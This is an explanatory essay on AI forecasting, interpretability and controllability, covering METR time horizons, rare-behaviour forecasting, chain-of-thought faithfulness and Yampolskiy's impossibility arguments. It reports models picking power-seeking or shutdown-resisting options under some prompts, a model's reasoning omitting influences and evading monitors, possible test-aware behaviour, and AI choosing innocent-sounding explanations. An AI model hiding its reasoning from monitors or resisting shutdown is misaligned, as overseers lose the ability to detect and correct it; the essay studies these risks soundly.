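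People who follow these trends closely have both overestimated and underestimated progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, perhaps an eight-hour horizon by August, but progress was only somewhat faster than before, with no very large jumps. Early in 2026, a METR researcher's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, a little above the long-run trend. That forecast was too low, according to a follow-up essay, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

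A larger surprise came in November 2026, when METR reported on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's own capability index had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. The result is hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

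A forecast may predict a benchmark score correctly and still be a poor guide to how AI performs at real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compares extrapolations from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own research. He estimates that AI could complete tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% reliability. The extrapolations gave task lengths 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Some of this gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while an expert at a particular job may be as much as ten times faster. Naam also adjusted the OpenAI figure himself. However, these caveats are unlikely to explain all of a gap of more than thirty times.

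The same companies' data show rapid improvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. But the length of a task is a weak guide to whether a model will complete it, because success also varies greatly with the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. METR's update found that models did worse where success depends on judgment, and METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

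### Will the model get this one right?

Developers can sometimes predict a model's average performance on a set of problems but not its performance on each one. Before finishing GPT-4, OpenAI forecast its average performance on a set of coding problems using models trained with as little as a thousandth of the compute. Krajewski and colleagues note that OpenAI also found that performance on some individual problems could get worse as models grew, even as the average improved smoothly.

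To predict success on a single task, researchers train an "assessor", a second model that estimates whether the first will succeed before it tries. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) compares three designs:

- The first assessor works from a demand profile, a list of 19 numbers that rate how much a question requires of various things, such as reasoning or specialist knowledge. It combines many decision trees to turn the profile into a probability of success.
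- A second one uses the same method but starts from a numerical summary of the words in the question.
- The third is a language model that the researchers trained further to read the question and predict the result.

All three learn from a record of which questions the first model got right and wrong. Training the demand-based assessor to predict one model took 4 seconds on a laptop chip, while training the language model to do so took 300 hours on a graphics processor.

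The paper reports that the assessors performed well on new questions of the kind they had learned from. Calibration error matters most here. If an assessor is well calibrated, the model succeeds on about 80 of every 100 tasks to which the assessor gives an 80% chance. An operator could use these forecasts to send doubtful tasks to a person, but still would not know which 20 of those 100 tasks will fail. Forecasts for unfamiliar kinds of task need a separate test.

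None of these assessors examines the first model's weights or internal activity. The demand profile offers a reason for a failure based on the task, such as that the question needed more specialist knowledge than the model usually handles, but it doesn't show how the model arrived at its particular wrong answer. An assessor that forecasts only "right" or "wrong" also doesn't distinguish harmless mistakes from catastrophic ones.

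### Behaviour too rare to appear in a test

A company may test a model on a thousand queries and then release it to users who send billions. A harmful answer that occurs once in 100,000 queries will probably not appear in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study mostly by researchers at Anthropic, describes a way to predict such answers before anyone has seen one.

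Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a query at first but give a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability *p* of a harmful answer for each test query, either by sampling many answers or by computing the probability that the model gives to a particular harmful text. They then extrapolate from the ten worst queries, those most likely to draw a harmful answer, to larger numbers of queries. Their method assumes that, for the worst queries, −ln *p* shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Krajewski and colleagues used the same kind of power law for benchmark scores.

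Suppose that a test has 1,000 queries. The worst query draws a harmful answer with probability 1 in 1,000. The tenth worst, which stands for the worst of 100, does so with probability 1 in 10,000. The values of −ln *p* are 6.9 and 9.2, so a tenfold increase in queries multiplies the value by 0.75. If that pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 queries should have a value of about 5.2, which is a probability of 0.6%. The worst of 100,000 should have a value of about 3.9, which is a probability of 2%, or about 20 times the highest in the test.

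Many small risks can also add up without any single bad query. The probability of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2) … (1 − pn)

where p1 to pn are the probabilities for the individual queries. If each of 500,000 queries has a probability of 1 in 100,000, at least one harmful answer is more than 99% likely.

The team tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several of Anthropic's models. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates give developers false confidence, and the new method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler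 one.

A second experiment concerned misaligned actions, such as seeking power or resisting shutdown. The researchers used a model to generate multiple-choice questions about such actions and 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a company gives a model to set it up for a particular job. They then used a small sample of prompts to forecast how likely the model would be to choose the bad option under the worst prompt. The average error was 5 percentage points. It rose to 14 points when no prompt in the sample had made the bad option the more likely choice, which is when a developer would need a forecast.

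Jones and colleagues assume that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers did. An attacker who learns from each refusal breaks that assumption, and so might a model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test. They also checked forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in queries. They expect the method to extend to a millionfold increase, from a thousand queries to a billion, but nobody has yet shown that it does.

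### What a training run will produce

A developer can use this method to forecast how often a model will explain how to make chlorine gas, but only if the developer has thought to test for that. The method also requires a finished model to question, so it cannot forecast the behavior of one that the company is about to train. Scaling laws do apply to that model, but they forecast only its loss or its score on an existing benchmark. An assessor cannot be used before training either, because it learns from the model's own record of successes and failures.

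Nobody has a method for listing, before a training run, the new things the resulting model will do. Developers can use earlier models to list abilities that might appear and test for them during training, which will catch some abilities early but miss any behaviour that nobody listed. Even for a listed ability, developers may only be able to state a probability in advance, because the experiments with random seeds suggest that two runs with identical data and settings can turn out differently.

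## Can the decisions of an AI system be explained?

A developer may know that a model will fail on about 20 of every 100 tasks and have no idea why it fails on any particular one. Yampolskiy argues that for some decisions of advanced AI, nobody will ever know. He makes two related claims in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019):

- Unexplainability means that for certain decisions of an intelligent system, no explanation can be both 100% accurate and comprehensible.
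- Incomprehensibility means that for certain decisions, no human can completely understand any explanation that is 100% accurate.

Yampolskiy's claim depends heavily on the words "certain decisions" and "100% accurate". As with control, he exempts narrow tools and expects a range of cases between them and superintelligence. Superintelligence is his main concern, although his main example involves a bank.

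### A hundred reasons for refusing a loan

Suppose a bank uses a neural network that reads 100 facts about an applicant and approves or refuses a loan. The bank could explain a refusal by handing over all 100 facts and every weight in the network, which would be exact but useless because it merely copies the network. Or it could name the two facts that counted most, such as missed payments and a short credit history. The applicant would understand this, but the other 98 facts also contributed, and together they can outweigh these two. A network that considered only the top two might have approved the loan. Yampolskiy concludes that explanations become less comprehensible as they become more accurate.

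The applicant probably wants an answer to a particular question, perhaps whether she was refused the loan because of her missed payments, rather than a copy of the network. The bank can find out by changing that one fact and running the network again. Suppose she scored 47 when she needed 50, and scores 58 once the bank removes the missed payments and leaves the other 99 facts alone. The bank can then tell her, "You would have got the loan without the missed payments," which is short, comprehensible and exactly true of this network.

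That sentence can fully answer one question and still leave many others open. She still doesn't know how the network treats missed payments in other people's applications, or whether it uses her postcode as a stand-in for her ethnic origin. The bank would have to run further tests to find out.

No explanation in science is 100% accurate in Yampolskiy's sense either. We explain the tides by the pull of the moon and the sun, leaving out the wind, the seabed and the shape of every harbour. We still consider the tides explained, because these details have little to do with why the sea rises and falls at all.

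### The compression argument

Yampolskiy also has a more general argument, which comes from data compression:

1. A decision follows completely from the input data and the model, so one very long number can encode everything behind it.
2. A useful explanation has to be shorter than the complete model but keep all the information relevant to the decision.
3. Producing such an explanation is therefore a form of lossless compression, like zipping a file.
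4. No method can losslessly compress every possible number.
5. Some decisions therefore have no such explanation.

No compression method can shorten every string. There are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings, counting the empty one. A method that shortened all eight would have to give two of them the same short version, and nobody could then tell which was the original. Most binary strings barely compress, and fewer than 1 in 500 of any given length can be shortened by ten digits or more.

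But this is a fact about all possible strings, most of which are random noise, and it doesn't show that any given decision is incompressible. A photograph of a blue sky can be compressed, even though most possible arrangements of pixels can't. Neural networks learn from data full of regularities, and some of what they learn is regular too. A few units and connections were enough for OpenAI to explain how its small sparse model closed quotation marks. The argument also assumes that we know what is "relevant to the decision". For the applicant who asked about missed payments, one rerun of the network supplied all the relevant information.

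Yampolskiy considers limiting an AI to decisions it knows it can explain. He rejects this because the AI would sometimes have to pass over the best decision, and doing so might be unsafe. This is a real drawback, but a bank or its regulator might accept slightly worse predictions in exchange for reasons it can check.

### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Yampolskiy's other argument treats an explanation as a proof that the decision was right. For example, a chess program could explain why it sacrificed its queen by showing that the move forces checkmate in 12 moves. But some proofs are too long for anyone to check, and Kurt Gödel showed that some true statements about whole numbers have no proof within a given system of axioms. If we treat decisions as mathematical statements and explanations as proofs, some decisions have no explanation.

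However, a proof that a decision was right is a justification, while people who investigate failures need to know how the system reached the decision. The damage score that Waymo's software gave the pole in Phoenix was apparently too low. A wrong score can't be proved correct, so if explanations were proofs of correctness, no mistake could be explained. Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent an investigator from finding out how the network arrived at the score, because a computation that finishes has a finite number of steps, and a machine can record and check every one.

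Both claims rest on equating explanation with proof, which is one reason *Impossibility Results in AI* does not count either as proven. The survey also notes that the original argument leaves open what to measure accuracy against. It does list a stricter result by Arthur Charlesworth as proven. He defined comprehending software as being able to produce correct proofs about it, and showed that no agent can comprehend itself in this sense. Yampolskiy infers that a system that does not comprehend itself could not explain itself. But people can explain some of their own actions without comprehending their whole brains, and outsiders can study a system even if it cannot study itself.

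Yampolskiy's argument about the limits of the human mind is stronger. Adults tell small children that a stork brings babies because the children could not follow an explanation of DNA and fertilization. He expects the gap between a superintelligence and the cleverest adult to be at least as wide. He also argues that a mind with a finite number of states can never fully understand one with a much greater number, but this doesn't follow. A child who has learned to add understands infinitely many sums, because one rule covers them all. Whether people could understand a superintelligence would depend on whether it had such rules and whether they could study its parts separately, and nobody can guarantee either.

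When the complete explanation of a decision is too long, people have to settle for a simplified one, and several simplified explanations may fit. Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that a system that chooses both its decisions and its explanations could pick the explanation that sounds most innocent, and that this gets easier the better it knows its audience. They only sketch a proof, but the same problem is familiar from politicians explaining their votes.

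An explanation therefore has to be faithful, meaning that it must match the computation that produced the output. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Researchers have developed several ways to explain a model's outputs without relying on the model's own explanations, each with a different test of faithfulness.

### Which inputs mattered?

Feature attribution is the technical version of the bank's short list. It takes a model, one input and usually a baseline to compare the input with, such as an average applicant or a black image. It gives each feature (a fact about the applicant, or a pixel) a number meant to show how much that feature contributed to the output.

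The simplest method is to take the gradient, the slope of the output as one feature changes slightly. This works for tiny changes but may mislead about large ones. Integrated Gradients, a popular alternative, moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input and measures the slope all the way along:

attribution of a feature = (its actual value − its baseline value) × its average slope along the line

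Another popular method, SHAP, starts from baseline values, restores the actual values one feature at a time, and averages the effect of each feature over all the possible orders. Both methods are "complete", which means that the attributions add up exactly:

sum of all attributions = output for this input − average output for the baseline

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) showed in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that completeness does not guarantee accuracy. For example, a lending model with income as its only feature might give a 20% chance of approval at the baseline income and a 60% chance at an applicant's income. Completeness then requires the attribution of income to be the difference, +40 percentage points. That figure is the same whether the chance of approval is still rising at her income or has peaked at a slightly lower income and is falling by hers, so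 it doesn't show whether a pay rise would help or hurt her.

Their theorem generalizes this. It covers every method that is complete and also "linear", a technical condition that SHAP and Integrated Gradients both meet. It applies to any class of models flexible enough to include ordinary neural networks. Suppose that a user wants to tell from the attribution alone whether a model has a certain behaviour near the applicant, such as an output that rises with income. Then

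sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

where sensitivity is the chance of detecting the behaviour in a model that has it, and specificity is the chance of correctly clearing a model that doesn't, both in the worst case. Someone who ignores the model and tosses a coin scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which is just as good.

A worst-case theorem may not describe real models, so the team also looked at average cases. For a family of very simple formulas with one random coefficient, the sign of the attribution was wrong at least a quarter of the time. The team also trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and measured each feature's true effect by varying the feature in small steps and rerunning the network. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance. The plain gradient and two similar methods could do better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was close to chance.

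People use these methods where mistakes matter. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took attributions near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival results. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that a single group of correlated features can make this kind of attribution fail, even in extremely simple functions. It proposes scoring groups of features instead.

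Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more basic approach, deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model many times. The bank did this when it reran the network without the missed payments. This approach supports the engineering reply because it needs no access to the weights. But it works only for questions somebody has thought to ask, and only near inputs somebody has tried.

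### Reading a model's internal activity

Researchers study how a model computes its output by examining its activations, the numbers that pass between its units as it processes an input. A language model keeps a long list of these numbers for each token. Each layer reads the list and adds to the numbers in it, and the last layer turns the final list into a prediction of the next token. The lists contain the information the model uses for its prediction, but a single number rarely represents a single idea.

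A probe tests for one idea at a time. Researchers collect activations from texts that have some property and from texts that lack it, for example Spanish and non-Spanish texts. They then fit a formula

score = w1h1 + w2h2 + … + wnhn

where the h's are the activations and the w's are weights chosen to separate the two groups. The probe takes in the activations for a new text and returns a score for how likely the text is to be Spanish. It is cheap, and researchers can check its accuracy on texts that they held back. But accuracy shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it. You can tell from a warm bonnet that somebody has just driven a car, but the warmth doesn't move the car.

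A probe also finds only what someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is meant to get around this. It is a separate network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

h ≈ a1d1 + a2d2 + … + amdm

Each d is a dictionary entry, usually called a feature, and each a measures how active that feature is. Training pushes the autoencoder to match the original closely and to set nearly all the a's to zero. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly, or have another model do this. For a new text, the autoencoder returns a short list of named features.

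One check is the reconstruction error, the part of the activations that the sum of features doesn't reproduce. If the original has a squared length of 100 and the leftover part has a squared length of 15, the dictionary accounts for 85% of the original. But even a small leftover part may strongly affect the model's predictions. A better check is to replace the original with the reconstruction inside the model and measure how much worse its predictions get. The features' names also need checking, because a feature that someone has called "legal language" based on its top examples may respond to other things.

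An attribution graph shows how the features active on a single prompt affect one another, which a list of features does not. To build one, researchers calculate how strongly each feature pushes each later one up or down, roughly the earlier feature's activity times the slope of the later feature with respect to it. The result is a diagram that runs from the words of the prompt through intermediate features to the output. Anything the autoencoder fails to capture isn't properly represented in the diagram, and a graph for one prompt may not hold for another.

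All these accounts imply what would happen if the activations were different, so researchers can test them by changing the activations. To test a claim about what part of a model's activity does on a given prompt, they change that part, perhaps by removing a feature, strengthening it or swapping it for another, and see what the model outputs. Since any large change can disrupt a model's output, a careful test also includes random changes of the same size. These tests are the closest thing the field has to controlled experiments, and some explanations that looked convincing have failed them.

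### Words that a model is ready to say

Anthropic's paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, relies heavily on interventions. It introduces the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal activity into words. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in the activations would alter the model's final activations, both at that token and at later ones. They averaged this over 1,000 texts:

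J = average of (change in final activations per unit change in this layer's activations)

The lens multiplies the activations at some point in a new text by J, then applies the model's last step, which turns final activations into a score for every token. This gives a ranked list of the words that these activations tend to make the model output, now or later. Because of the averaging, the list reflects what the model is ready to output in general, not only what it is about to write.

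For example, the researchers gave the model the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". It answered "8", and "spider" appeared in the lens at intermediate layers, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. This suggests that the model first identified the animal and then recalled how many legs it has. When the researchers tested this by replacing the "spider" part of the activity with the "ant" part and leaving everything else unchanged, the model answered "6".

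Across 50 questions of this type, the swap produced the answer the explanation predicted in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model in the study, and in 70% on the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The researchers also ruled out the possibility that what they had identified as "spider" was actually "8", because swapping the animal worked at earlier layers than swapping the number, as one would expect if the model identified the animal first.

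This shows that a decision made with an enormous number of weights can still have a short explanation that people understand and that predicts the result of an experiment. Yampolskiy's argument from the billions of factors behind each decision would have led us to expect otherwise. The finding doesn't refute him, though, because his claim is only about certain decisions.

But the explanation often fails. In a harder test, the researchers swapped one country, month, animal or number for another across 16 kinds of question, such as the capital of a country or its language. The answer changed as predicted in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and badly for number words. Most failures came when the original word had appeared only faintly in the lens. Perhaps the model handles small numbers somewhere else, or represents them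 in a form the lens can't read.

Sometimes a word is present inside a model but doesn't affect its output. The researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 passages in a language such as Spanish, without naming the language, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside the model. When they asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" showed up in the lens in both cases, so someone who had only read the lens might have concluded that it caused the model to write in Spanish, but the swap contradicts that explanation.

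The team found something similar with probes. They built one for each unspoken intermediate idea, such as a country the question refers to only indirectly, and split it into a part readable with the lens and a remainder. The readable part accounted for only 10–15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed it as predicted in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers also blocked its effect through the readable part. Most of what such a probe detects may therefore have little effect on the answer.

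The lens also leaves out most of what happens inside the model. About 25 words are active at a time in the part it can read, and they never account for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. When the researchers heavily suppressed this part, accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step fell to near zero, but the model classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Anthropic's summary for general readers lists fluent speech, correct grammar and simple facts among the things that do not depend on this part. In another test, Sonnet 4.5 broke its lines of text at about the right width, so it must have tracked their length. But numbers appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked a question that depended on the length.

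*Verbalizable Representations* reports other limits. The lens has entries only for single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words that a reader has to put together. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them. Some lists make no sense to anyone, and the researchers have not measured how often this happens. The output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. The researchers also decline to claim that every sophisticated plan would have to show up in the lens.

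Anthropic studied its own models here, but outsiders can look at the lens's readings on open models. The results are most useful for answering a specific question, such as whether the model used a certain idea in reaching its answer. Researchers are still far from being able to explain everything that went into an answer.

### What a model writes about its own reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This explanation is much easier to obtain because it comes with every answer, and it is in ordinary language, so a bank could read why its model refused the loan.

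A chain of thought is itself output, so it may not show how the model reached its answer. The model computes each word of it with the same hidden activity as any other word, and training that rewards correct answers does not by itself reward an accurate account of the reasoning behind them. People have a similar problem. Most can't say how they recognize a face, and Yampolskiy mentions experiments in which patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated made up reasons for their actions afterward.

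Anthropic's lens directly shows reasoning that a model doesn't write down. Researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying out a sentence about a painting. The model wrote only that sentence, but in the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" at one layer and "seven" at a later one.

Written reasoning can also be a real part of the computation. Suppressing the activity that the lens reads harmed Sonnet 4.5's results on school mathematics problems much less when the model could write out its steps. It had apparently written down what it would otherwise have had to hold internally. A chain of thought is therefore most informative when the task is too long for the model to do without writing anything down. If the model can do the task internally, the text may play little part in producing the answer.

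Researchers can test the faithfulness of a chain of thought without examining the model's internals. They ask the same questions many times with and without a hint. If the hint shifts the answers, they check whether the written reasoning reveals the hint's influence. OpenAI uses tests like this to measure "monitorability", or how well a second model can infer from the chain of thought what the first model did and what influenced it.

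In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra's monitorability is lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes this mostly to Astra's shorter chains of thought, which often omit or weaken the evidence the monitor needs. Sometimes Astra writes almost nothing. When the two models' chains of thought are equally long, most of the gap disappears.

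In some tests, a model's chain of thought has left out something that influenced its answer. On one set of health questions, the testers introduced a change that shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave a reason that seemed unrelated to the change. The reason would have convinced anyone reading a single answer, and only a comparison across many answers revealed the influence. Astra's final answers to the same questions mentioned the influence more often than its predecessor's did, even though its chain of thought had become less revealing.

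OpenAI found that Astra can do far more than earlier models without writing any reasoning, and is better at controlling what its chain of thought looks like when told to. The company was still investigating the causes, but was fairly confident that it had not put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought by grading it in training.

Most of the evidence that Astra could hide its reasoning from a monitor comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed it to try. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning encoded in innocent text, and reports that Astra respects safety restrictions better than its predecessor. But monitorability also fell in tests where Astra was not instructed to hide its reasoning. OpenAI writes that if the trend continues in later models, it would probably soon be much less confident that it could detect many forms of misbehaviour. It is looking into alternatives, including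 monitors that read activations, which would have to pass the same faithfulness tests as the methods above.

In 2025, several OpenAI researchers had already co-written a paper that called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI, as Gizmodo recalled when Astra came out. It is fragile partly because companies can change how their models reason. Astra uses "looped Transformers", a design that sends activations through the same layers repeatedly, so a model can do more computing before it writes a word. OpenAI is quite confident that changes in architecture do not account for Astra's greater control over its chain of thought.

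The safety experts quoted by Fortune (2026) were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies following its example and taking the technique further, until people could no longer read any of the steps in a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping chains of thought monitorable.

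## Is it impossible to control an AI more capable than people?

Yampolskiy bases his case against control on a contradiction in what people want from a superintelligence, not on the failures of today's systems. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, a fuller version of *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2022) collects more than 30 descriptions of the control problem and condenses them into one question: how can humanity stay safely in control while benefiting from an intelligence superior to its own?

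"In control" can mean several things. Yampolskiy distinguishes four by imagining a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!"

- Under explicit control, the car takes the order literally and stops at once, even in the middle of a highway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the hard shoulder.
- Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger probably needs a toilet and pulls in at the next rest stop.
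- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order. It stops at the gym because it believes that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

The car relies more on its own judgment and less on the passenger's words with each step down the list. Yampolskiy claims that none of the four types can provide both safety and control with 100% certainty.

### An order to disobey

His argument against explicit control borrows from the liar paradox, the sentence "This sentence is false":

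1. An AI under explicit control carries out every order it receives.
2. Someone can give it the order "Disobey!"
3. If the AI obeys this order, it disobeys, and if it disobeys, it has not carried out the order.
4. There is therefore an order that the AI cannot carry out, so nobody has complete explicit control over it.

The second premise requires an AI that accepts any sentence as an order. A car with a single stop button doesn't accept sentences, so nobody can give it the paradoxical order. The third premise holds if the order refers to itself. If "Disobey!" refers to later orders instead, the AI can obey it by ignoring the next order.

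The problem is the first premise, which defines control as obedience to every possible order, including contradictory ones. We could instead define control as obedience to every order that can be carried out. Yampolskiy already sets aside orders such as "draw a four-sided triangle", which he regards as impossible to fulfil but not paradoxical. If the AI responded to the order "Disobey!" with an error message, its owner would not lose any control that people want.

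A human employee cannot carry out the order either, but managers don't conclude from this that their staff are out of control. Yampolskiy and Brcic acknowledge in their survey, *Impossibility Results in AI*, that the result holds for any sufficiently complex agent that someone tries to control explicitly, including a human being, and even for a person's attempt to control himself. They call this counter-intuitive and ask for more work on what explicit control means.

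The argument gives no reason to fear superintelligence in particular. Its conclusion may be true, but the proof doesn't depend on the AI's intelligence, so it would apply equally to a fairly simple voice assistant. Yampolskiy could reply that people are uncontrollable too, and he does suggest that AI is uncontrollable because humans are hard to control. But humans are hard to control because they have their own aims and can hide them, rather than because they get stuck on paradoxes.

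The car that stops in the middle of the highway when told to stop is a better argument against explicit control than a logic puzzle. A system that does exactly what people say will sometimes do something dangerous that they didn't mean, and this problem gets worse as the system becomes more capable.

### Who has the final say?

For the other types of control, Yampolskiy relies on a dilemma:

1. Either people have the final say over what the AI does, or the AI has it.
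2. If people have it, they may give unsafe orders, whether by mistake or out of malice.
3. If the AI has it, people are not in control.
4. Therefore no arrangement provides both safety and control.

The first premise leaves out arrangements in which the final say is divided. Passengers in a lift choose the floor, but they can't make it move with the doors open. They have lost some control to the machine, but engineers and inspectors set that rule and can change it. "People" in the premise therefore covers at least two groups, those who use a system and those who set its limits. Yampolskiy objects that an AI that is safe from malicious users also takes away everyone else's freedom to use it as they see fit. The lift also limits everyone's freedom, but hardly anyone minds being unable to ride with the doors open. The objection has more force for a general AI, because people disagree about which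 orders it should refuse.

The second premise is true of every tool. It rules out safety only if safety means that nobody can ever cause harm, a standard that even a kitchen knife does not meet.

The third premise is the strongest. Yampolskiy compares humanity under delegated control to a baby with loving parents, well looked after but not in charge. He applies this to Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. Yampolskiy thinks such an AI would serve a hypothetical future humanity, and people alive today would have to accept its values or be replaced.

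An adviser can share our values and still be useful because it knows more than we do. A doctor may want exactly what her patient wants, a long life without pain, and be useful because she knows more medicine. So Yampolskiy is wrong that a superintelligent adviser must by definition have different values from ours because one with the same values would not be very useful. The argument still leaves a worry about whether people could overrule a superintelligence, as a patient can ignore his doctor. That depends on how it was built and what it could do, and the definitions of the four types don't settle it.

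Yampolskiy offers very little argument about implicit and aligned control. He calls them intermediates that trade safety against control without guaranteeing either. On the forum LessWrong, where von Wendt and Ellen published a summary of the paper, one reader complained that the paper treats two extremes and dismisses everything between them. The complaint is fair, and *Impossibility Results in AI* likewise leaves the question open for implicit, aligned and delegated control. Yampolskiy even allows for something close to what his opponents want, a balance in which people give up some of the AI's capability in return for some control. He writes that such a system could be very beneficial and present only a limited risk.

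### The worst case

Yampolskiy analyses only the hardest version of the problem, controlling a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He explains that computer scientists and cryptographers also study the worst case, and that anyone who solved it could handle the easier versions.

If people could control a self-improving superintelligence, they could control less capable systems too. But a proof that they can't control a superintelligence would not show that they can't control a system that is somewhat better than they are at most tasks and can't alter itself. Yampolskiy again exempts narrow tools and leaves the systems between those tools and superintelligence for future work, so his paper does not show at what point AI systems become uncontrollable.

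He concentrates on the worst case anyway because he thinks advancing technology will eventually force people to face it. This forecast about what companies and governments will do may be right, but it doesn't fit well with his own proposals. He recommends considering moratoriums and partial bans, and investigating collections of powerful but narrow AIs as an alternative to a single general one. If such measures can work, the worst case is avoidable.

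Security experts have a better reason to assume the worst, because an intelligent opponent looks for the weakest point, as a burglar looks for an unlocked window. How far this applies to an AI depends on whether its aims conflict with its makers' aims. If they do, average performance in tests is a poor guide, and Yampolskiy's choice is sensible. He assumes such a conflict more than he argues for it, writing that without an effective safety program a misaligned AI is the only possible outcome.

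### Is partial safety worth anything?

Yampolskiy writes that "there is no such thing as partial safety" with respect to existential impacts, those that threaten humanity's survival. Taken literally, this can't be right. A method that cut the risk of extinction from one in six to one in a thousand would make people much safer, even though some risk would remain.

But repetition makes the claim more plausible. If a civilization runs the same independent risk *r* of extinction every year, then

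chance of surviving *n* years = (1 − *r*)^*n*

With a risk of 1% a year, the chance of surviving a century is about 37%. Reducing the risk to 0.1% a year raises that chance to about 90%, but the chance of surviving 10,000 years at the lower rate is still less than 1 in 20,000. Yampolskiy presumably has this in mind when he says that every security system eventually fails, and that if yours has not failed yet, you should "just wait longer".

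The formula assumes that the risk never falls. If the annual risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total risk over all future years stays below 2%. Partial safety is then very valuable, because it gives people time to make the next system safer. The main question is whether safety methods improve faster than the systems they are meant to restrain. Yampolskiy expects the systems to improve faster, and points out that each new safety mechanism can introduce its own vulnerabilities. But he gives no measured rates of improvement for either, and they can't be deduced by logic alone.

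Yampolskiy himself recommends making AI safer when it can't be made 100% safe, as he does in his paper on unpredictability. *Impossibility Results in AI* says probabilistic guarantees are attainable and asks how strong they need to be. That depends on how much risk people are willing to accept and what they would get in return.

### Who has to prove what?

Yampolskiy's other main argument is that the burden of proof lies with those who claim the control problem can be solved. He writes that nobody has proved it solvable even in principle, or has a prototype of a control mechanism that might work for a superintelligence. He would like those who claim it can be solved to present a working method, not just a theoretical claim. In 2022 he drew the fairly modest conclusion that people should consider moratoriums and partial bans, but by 2026 he was calling for a permanent ban on general superintelligence.

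To his credit, Yampolskiy quotes his opponents at length. Yudkowsky, who is very worried about AI, replies that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every design anyone will ever think of, so a single working design would refute it. He also distinguishes between "impossible" meaning that a mathematical proof rules something out, given certain axioms, and "impossible" meaning "I can't see any way to do that". Yampolskiy says he is seeking the first kind of impossibility, but he proves in that sense only that no one can obey a paradoxical order.

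Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues that clean algorithmic problems can usually be either solved or proved impossible within about ten years. Early failures are therefore weak evidence that a problem can't be solved. He adds that a proof of impossibility would make it easier for everyone to agree not to build dangerous systems. Christiano's argument supports Yampolskiy's research programme but not Yampolskiy's conclusion.

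Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, who study the theory of general AI, concede that controlling a system much more intelligent than people may be nearly impossible if it is trying to escape. But they argue that people have an advantage because people design the system and decide its goals, and that an AI that only tries to help people is no threat, however intelligent it becomes.

Yampolskiy's general answer is that these are opinions, whereas impossibility results support his side. This overstates the difference, because he notes that earlier claims of uncontrollability also lacked proof or rigour, and his proof covers only a degenerate case.

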